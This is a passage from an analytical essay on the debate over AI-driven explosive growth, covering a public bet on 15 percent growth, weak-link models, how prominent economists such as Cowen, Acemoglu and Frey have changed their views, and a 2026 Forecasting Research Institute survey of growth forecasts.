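Lawrence Summers's worry about weak demand also applies to the third assumption. If wages fall while profits soar, ordinary households may not be able to buy what the machines produce. Takeoff modelers can reply that firms would buy much of the output themselves, in the form of more chips, power plants and robots. But firms would do this only while their owners expected the new equipment to earn a profit.

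Economists, as well as independent forecasters on the takeoff side, have considered double-digit growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, presents three scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and GDP grows 15 percent a year. The extreme scenario illustrates what would follow from very fast automation. It isn't a forecast, so it is consistent with coauthor Charles Jones's view that weak links will probably make the acceleration slow.

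### The bet on 15 percent

In August 2026, Benjamin Moll bet $40,000 that American income per person will not soon jump. William MacAskill, who had earlier warned that technological progress might stagnate, bet $10,000 that income will jump. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. Andrew Ho has put up another $200,000 on Moll's side, against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

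MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, counting only peaks at least a year old. The comparison is with a peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if statisticians someday include AI systems.

At four-to-one odds, the bet favors MacAskill if the chance of such a jump is above 20 percent and Moll if it is below. The odds are not an exact measure of what either man believes, especially since MacAskill's winnings would go to charities working on AI safety and similar risks.

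Moll could win even if his baseline were wrong. Growth of 10 percent a year by 2033 would be at least twice what he and Imas consider reasonable, but he would still win. He would also win under Jones and Tonetti's fast forecast, in which growth hasn't reached 15 percent even by 2040. MacAskill could win with growth well below the 30 percent that defines explosive growth.

The United States has grown this fast before, when output rose by more than 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943 as the government put idle workers and factories to work for the war. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth published in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. These cases show that an economy can physically expand that quickly. But wartime America had idle resources, and the poorer countries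 could copy existing technology. A country at the technological frontier in 2033 would need AI to supply an equally large source of growth.

### Could robots and AI researchers remove the bottlenecks?

The takeoff side's main reply is that today's weak links won't stay weak. Jones and Tonetti name tasks that people will probably do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and calming a patient with dementia through the night. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outdo people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The writer expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, with energy replacing human labor as the main bottleneck.

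That difference in dates explains most of the disagreement, as the post recognizes when it notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show a break in the trend. The post's evidence for a break comes mostly from cognitive tests, such as the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The claim that robots will improve in the same way is an extrapolation. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software can already learn about as well as people and that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering, but such engineering can take many years when it involves factories, supply chains and safety tests.

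The post also goes too far in saying that substitution among tasks stops mattering once human labor is no longer the bottleneck. If energy is essential and hard to expand, it limits output in the same way. Even if machines did every job, they could improve some goods much faster than others, and spending would drift toward the slow ones. An energy bottleneck would still differ from a labor bottleneck, because investment can build more power plants but can't quickly produce more people.

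In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) identifies several features missing from Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The model also treats AI research like any other research, so AI can't improve itself faster than the whole economy improves. And it has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as firms bought chips. Adding any of these features would speed up growth, though Coey acknowledges that they are much easier to suggest than to model.

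Epoch AI has built such a model, called GATE. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it has automated between 50 and 70 percent of them. These results surprised GATE's creators.

Fast automation is one reason a growth surge can come so early. In the harmonic-mean example, automating 30 of the 100 tasks and moving the freed resources to the other 70 doubles output. That adds about 3.6 percent a year if it takes 20 years, and nearly 20 percent a year if it takes four. The surge would end when automation paused, because it comes from a one-time rise in the level of output. Weak links therefore keep growth modest only if automation is also slow or displaced workers have trouble finding useful work.

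Slow adoption may limit growth from AI less than it did with earlier technologies, because there are good reasons to expect faster adoption in office work. Electric motors took decades to raise factory productivity because owners had to replace buildings and rearrange machines. An AI agent runs over networks that firms already have and can learn a job from the documents and software that employees use. It could also do some of the reorganizing itself, such as rewriting old programs.

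Slow adoption could limit how quickly very capable AI raises growth. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. Even a very capable digital employee needs someone to give it access, check its work and accept responsibility for its mistakes. Moll and Imas argue for similar reasons that AI differs from a sudden arrival of a million new workers. Some of these delays should shrink as AI agents become more reliable, but laws, customers' habits and construction times will change more slowly than software.

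### What remains of the 2010s case

The new arguments hardly rely on Gordon's claim that the great inventions could happen only once. Jones expects AI to have larger effects than electricity or the internet, and to change life between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. A baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth is also far above anything the stagnationists forecast, and would be roughly the fastest sustained growth in US history.

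The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find still stands, but it now leads to a different forecast. Jones and Tonetti use an estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find (φ = −2) from Jones's earlier work with Bloom, and growth in their model still accelerates because machines take over more of the research. Jones (2025) suggests that AI could at least help keep growth at its usual 2 percent.

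Gordon's observations about particular industries have held up better than his theory. In the new arguments, the industries that he thought computers had changed least, such as construction and health care, are the weak links that limit growth. The long delays that Paul David found in the history of electricity also remain part of these arguments, and Tyler Cowen now emphasizes bottlenecks too.

Cost disease may explain part of the slowdown that started the debate. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) finds that it contributed importantly to the fall in American productivity growth after the Second World War, as production shifted toward services that improve slowly. To that extent, growth slowed because farms and factories had improved so much that they became a smaller part of the economy. AI could shrink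 office work's share of the economy in the same way, leaving mostly work that machines still do badly.

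## How did economist commentators change position after 2023?

Most of the well-known economists in this debate now rate AI's abilities far higher than they did in the 2010s, but few have raised their growth forecasts by much. One of the best known has become more pessimistic.

### Cowen's half point

In November 2020, Tyler Cowen included GPT-3 in a list of promising breakthroughs. In February 2025, he guessed in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025) that AI would add only half a percentage point to annual growth, and stressed that this estimate did not reflect doubts about the models. In April 2025, after trying OpenAI's o3 model, he wrote on Marginal Revolution that he considered it artificial general intelligence.

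Cowen expects people to limit how much AI speeds up growth. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of government approval would still limit how many reached patients. He also expects people to become the weak links in teams that include AI systems, wasting much of a better model's extra intelligence. Growth has stayed near 2 percent through enormous changes in technology. He admits he can't fully explain why, but he thinks anyone who forecasts a very different rate should first explain that stability.

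Cowen repeated the forecast in a May 2026 speech, covered in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said growth would rise only from 2 to 2.5 percent because 40 to 50 percent of the economy, including government, health care and higher education, would be "very slow to adjust". In 2011 he had argued that spending in much the same sectors bought little of value.

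Those sectors can't fully account for the forecast. If half the economy doesn't speed up at all, the other half needs to speed up by only one point for total growth to rise by half a point. So Cowen must also expect AI to do fairly little for the firms that adopt it readily. Growth of 2.5 percent rather than 2 would make the country about 16 percent richer after 30 years. That would help with the federal debt, as he says, but it seems small beside his prediction that nearly everyone's job will change radically. He does call the half point "very much a guess".

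### Charles Jones, Summers, Krugman and Furman

In 2014 Charles Jones treated machines that replace workers as a speculative possibility. He now thinks they may well make growth accelerate, though only slowly, because the tasks that are hardest to automate ("weak links") limit output. He had already worked out with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones how AI could cause explosive growth, so he has mainly changed his mind about which case deserves attention, rather than about the theory.

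Jones has also begun to write about the dangers of AI. His 2024 article "The A.I. Dilemma" is about how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In a 2025 paper he argued that spending 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce that risk could be worthwhile even if one counts only people alive today.

Lawrence Summers took no position in 2014 on whether technological progress had slowed. In a 2024 interview he said AI could eventually replace almost all human labor, but warned against expecting a productivity miracle within the next few years. He sat on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to November 2025, so he had an interest in AI's success.

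Paul Krugman described the takeoff argument long before most of his colleagues. In a *New York Times* blog post in December 2012, responding to Robert Gordon, he imagined robots that could do everything a person can and noted that they would remove any limit on GDP per person. He didn't think such robots were close, but he thought Gordon was probably wrong about diminishing returns to technology, because computers were learning to do many tasks from large amounts of data. In a March 2023 column, four months after ChatGPT appeared, he expected AI's large economic effects in the 2030s rather than the next few years. The two statements are compatible, but far more capable systems have appeared since the second.

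Jason Furman's views on growth have also been fairly steady. In a 2016 speech, as President Obama's chief economic adviser, he said the country needed more AI because productivity growth was so weak. In November 2026 he still considered the signs of productivity gains from AI debatable and small.

### Brynjolfsson announces the harvest

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in 2017 that AI's productivity gains would arrive after a delay. He still holds that theory but has changed his mind about the timing. In early 2026 he wrote in the *Financial Times* that the delay was ending and that the United States was entering a "harvest phase", according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling the productivity revival a "wake-up call" about the coming economic transformation.

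According to The Decoder, he based his 2.7 percent estimate for 2025 on revised figures that lowered job growth by about 403,000. Output had kept growing strongly, so fewer workers were producing more. His estimate turned out higher than the official one, and some of the growth in output may have come from building data centers rather than from using AI.

Even Daniel Rock, who developed the productivity J-curve with Brynjolfsson, doubts that generative AI is visible in the national figures yet. He thinks the gains now appearing come from the machine learning of the 2010s. If he is right, the larger gains are still to come, but an outsider would find it hard to distinguish this from AI having contributed little. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Andrew McAfee also have a commercial interest in the question because they co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

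Gordon, on the other side of their bet, has not changed his position. In 2018 he expected the effects of AI to be "evolutionary", and he told Marketplace for *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that "it's not going to be a revolution". He still compared recent inventions with trucks replacing horses and airplanes replacing trains. His reasons have changed a little. In 2018 he stressed what robots and AI did badly, while in 2025 he doubted that AI could automate a large enough share of tasks to matter for the whole economy. He said he would be happy if AI surprised him. He was speaking in March 2025, before AI agents could often complete a day's worth of programming.

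### Acemoglu and Korinek

Daron Acemoglu's growth estimate has hardly changed either. His 2024 estimates of the ten-year gain in total factor productivity were 0.66 and 0.53 percent, and in June 2026 he still put it at about 0.55 percent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. AI improved enormously in those two years, so keeping the estimate nearly the same requires strong evidence that firms will be unable to use that progress.

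His view of the risks has changed more, and he now worries about how AI systems behave as well as about the people who own them. In his 2021 paper "Harms of AI", he worried mainly about how companies and governments would use the technology, such as by exploiting personal data, automating too many jobs and damaging democratic debate. In the autumn of 2026 he discussed AI online with the economist Joshua Gans, who collected their posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). Acemoglu granted that current models have "impressive capabilities", but suggested that AI companies might be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". He thinks current models obviously do things that conflict with human objectives, though he also asks whose objectives those are.

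Anton Korinek started from the opposite position and has not publicly changed it. Before 2023 he had written about how society should prepare for a decline in work and had reviewed a draft of Davidson's report on explosive growth. In a 2024 paper he modeled an economy in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapsed unless governments redistributed income.

But his subject has become far more respectable. In September 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research published *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026).

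### Frey's verification tax

Carl Frey became known for a warning about mass automation. In 2013 he and Michael Osborne circulated "The Future of Employment", which estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 occupations. Machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford helped them label 70 of the occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model to these labels, using nine features of a job, such as how much originality, persuasion or finger dexterity it needed, and used the model to give every occupation a probability of being automatable. About 47 percent of American workers held jobs with a probability above 70 percent. Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do those jobs within a decade or two.

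They estimated what would be technically possible and didn't predict how many jobs would disappear. They also judged whole occupations at once. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers did, which vary within an occupation, and put the American figure at 9 percent.

Still, the 47 percent figure suggested a large potential gain in productivity. If employers had automated all those jobs over 20 years and the displaced workers had become equally productive elsewhere, output per worker would have grown about 3.2 percent a year from this alone.

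Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, doubts that AI will match even the short productivity boom from computers. Computers gave people a faster way to find and calculate things, and a spreadsheet's arithmetic is reliable. AI produces finished-looking work that can be wrong in plausible ways, so whoever is responsible for the result has to check it. Frey calls this extra work a "verification tax". If AI cuts the time to draft a contract from ten hours to one, but a lawyer then spends six hours checking it, the saving is three hours rather than nine.

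His examples show how much the tax can vary. An AI assistant made customer support workers about 14 percent more productive on average, in a job where answers are fairly standard and easy to judge. Experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI, largely because they had to write instructions, wait, and review the results. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing invented citations, which the opposing lawyers discovered.

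The programming result came from tools available in early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Software can also do much of the checking, since programs can run tests on new code and proof checkers can confirm a theorem without a mathematician reading every line. Frey agrees that AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and results are easy to test, so his argument is strongest for law and medicine. He also cites the San Francisco Fed's adjusted national figures, in which output per hour rose only 0.2 percent in a year, but one year of that series is weak evidence.

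Frey has gone from warning about how much work machines could replace to doubting that they will raise productivity much. These positions don't contradict each other, because a machine may be able to do a job without doing it reliably enough to save much labor. AI also developed differently from what he expected in 2013, when he and Osborne treated creative work as one of the main obstacles to automation. Generative AI could write and draw before robots could do most housework.

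### Four kinds of movement

The table groups the ten economists by how their public statements changed.

| Pattern | Economists | Subject of the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do far more, but growth rises slowly | Cowen, Charles Jones, Summers | Capability; for Jones, also growth and risks |
| Same general view of growth, with attention to timing | Brynjolfsson, Krugman, Furman | Growth: Brynjolfsson now sees the gains arriving |
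| Lower hopes for productivity | Frey | Growth |
| No change found in the view of growth | Gordon, Acemoglu, Korinek | Risks, for Acemoglu |

None of the economists who used to expect slow or ordinary growth now forecasts explosive growth. Several accept the takeoff writers' account of what AI can do, but think slow institutions or human bottlenecks will matter more.

### What 69 economists forecast

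The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group similar questions between October 2025 and February 2026 and published the results in March 2026. It surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey took about eight hours to complete.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030.

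- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take a person five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere people can, and robots do the dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

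In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios did not specify how widely firms would use AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent probability, the moderate one 47.4 percent, and the rapid one 14.0 percent. The other groups gave similar answers, and every group thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than slow progress. The growth figures in the table are median forecasts for US GDP, in percent a year. The institute combined the two groups of AI professionals into one, "AI experts".

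| Group | Chance of rapid progress, percent | Growth 2025–29 | Growth 2025–29 if rapid | Growth 2045–49 | Growth 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 16.1 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 12.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 18.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The "around 4 percent" for 2045–49 in the Forecasting Research Institute's abstract is for economists and AI experts combined, while the 3.5 percent in its summary is for economists alone.

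The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth is above most official forecasts, which are near 2 percent for the next few years and lower after that, so they do expect AI to help. But even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect growth of only 3.5 percent after another 15 to 20 years. The median economist gave growth a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 7 percent, which is still far below explosive growth.

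GDP growth captures only part of the change that the economists expect. They forecast that, with rapid progress, output per hour would grow 4.0 percent a year in 2045–49, above the 2.82 percent that Gordon calculated for 1920 to 1970. GDP would grow more slowly than output per hour because the share of adults in the labor force would fall from 62.6 percent in early 2025 to 55.0 percent in 2050, compared with 58.3 percent in their ordinary forecast. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth, up from 71.2 percent in 2023.

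### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasts differ mainly because people disagree about how fast AI will improve. The institute's researchers reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variation in the economists' forecasts. For growth in 2025–29, about 16 percent of the variation came from disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI progress would produce, and 0.3 percent came from disagreement about how much progress there would be. The rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

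Disagreement about AI matters little in this sample because the median economist thinks rapid progress would add only 0.8 points to growth in 2025–29. A quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more, but moving from 6.7 to 20 percent changes the overall growth forecast by only about 0.1 points. If rapid progress meant growth of 30 percent, the same move would change the forecast by more than 3.5 points. People who believe in a takeoff therefore have much more reason to argue about how fast AI will improve.

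The calculation has some weaknesses. Two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress could picture different machines, especially robots. The researchers also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, so some disagreement about AI counts as disagreement about the economy. This second problem is probably small, because the median growth forecasts for 2025–29 in those two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart.

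### Anchoring or a belief in bottlenecks?

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the economists expected so little extra growth partly because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited the time needed to build power plants and data centers, an aging population, trade wars and political instability. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

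But the survey's interface prominently displayed past growth of around 2.5 percent, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to that figure. They may have done so whatever scenario they were asked to imagine.

In February 2026, the median economist in the institute's regular survey of AI experts gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main study. The median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5 percent in both, but for 2045–49 it was 3.0 percent in the survey and 2.5 percent in the main study. The panels contained different people, so it is hard to say whether the more optimistic view of AI caused the difference.

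Bottlenecks explain the forecasts for the 2020s well enough, since machines that reach human ability only around 2030 can't raise average growth much in the five years before. The forecasts for 2045–49 are harder to defend that way. By then, robots as cheap and reliable as people would have existed for at least 15 years, and they could do much of the building and caring work that economists usually name as weak links. Laws, energy shortages and a preference for human company could still slow growth. But Moll and Imas, who also stress such bottlenecks, have a baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth, which is higher than the median economist's forecast even with rapid progress.

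Anchoring therefore probably explains some of the economists' caution about the 2040s. It can't be the only reason, since the AI experts answered the same survey and forecast 5.3 percent. The institute could measure the effect by showing past growth to only a random half of the respondents.

### How far do these economists represent the profession?

The ten commentators are a poor sample of economists. They became prominent partly because they held strong views, so the sample would miss an economist who quietly changed their mind. Several also have a reputation, a bet or a company that depends on their views.

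The survey covers more ordinary specialists, but only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts on economics and AI whom the institute invited finished it. Of the 69 economists in the final sample, 43 worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. The 69 were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference, but the researchers couldn't adjust for interest in the subject.

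Most of the commentators and most of the survey respondents expect very capable AI to raise growth modestly. The two groups overlap little, so many economists who study growth or AI probably share this view. In 2025, most members of the Clark Center's panel of leading American economists similarly agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure how much.

None of this shows how many economists changed their minds, because nobody asked a comparable sample the same questions before 2023. The nearest comparison is Chicago Booth's poll from around 2013, which had no questions about AI.
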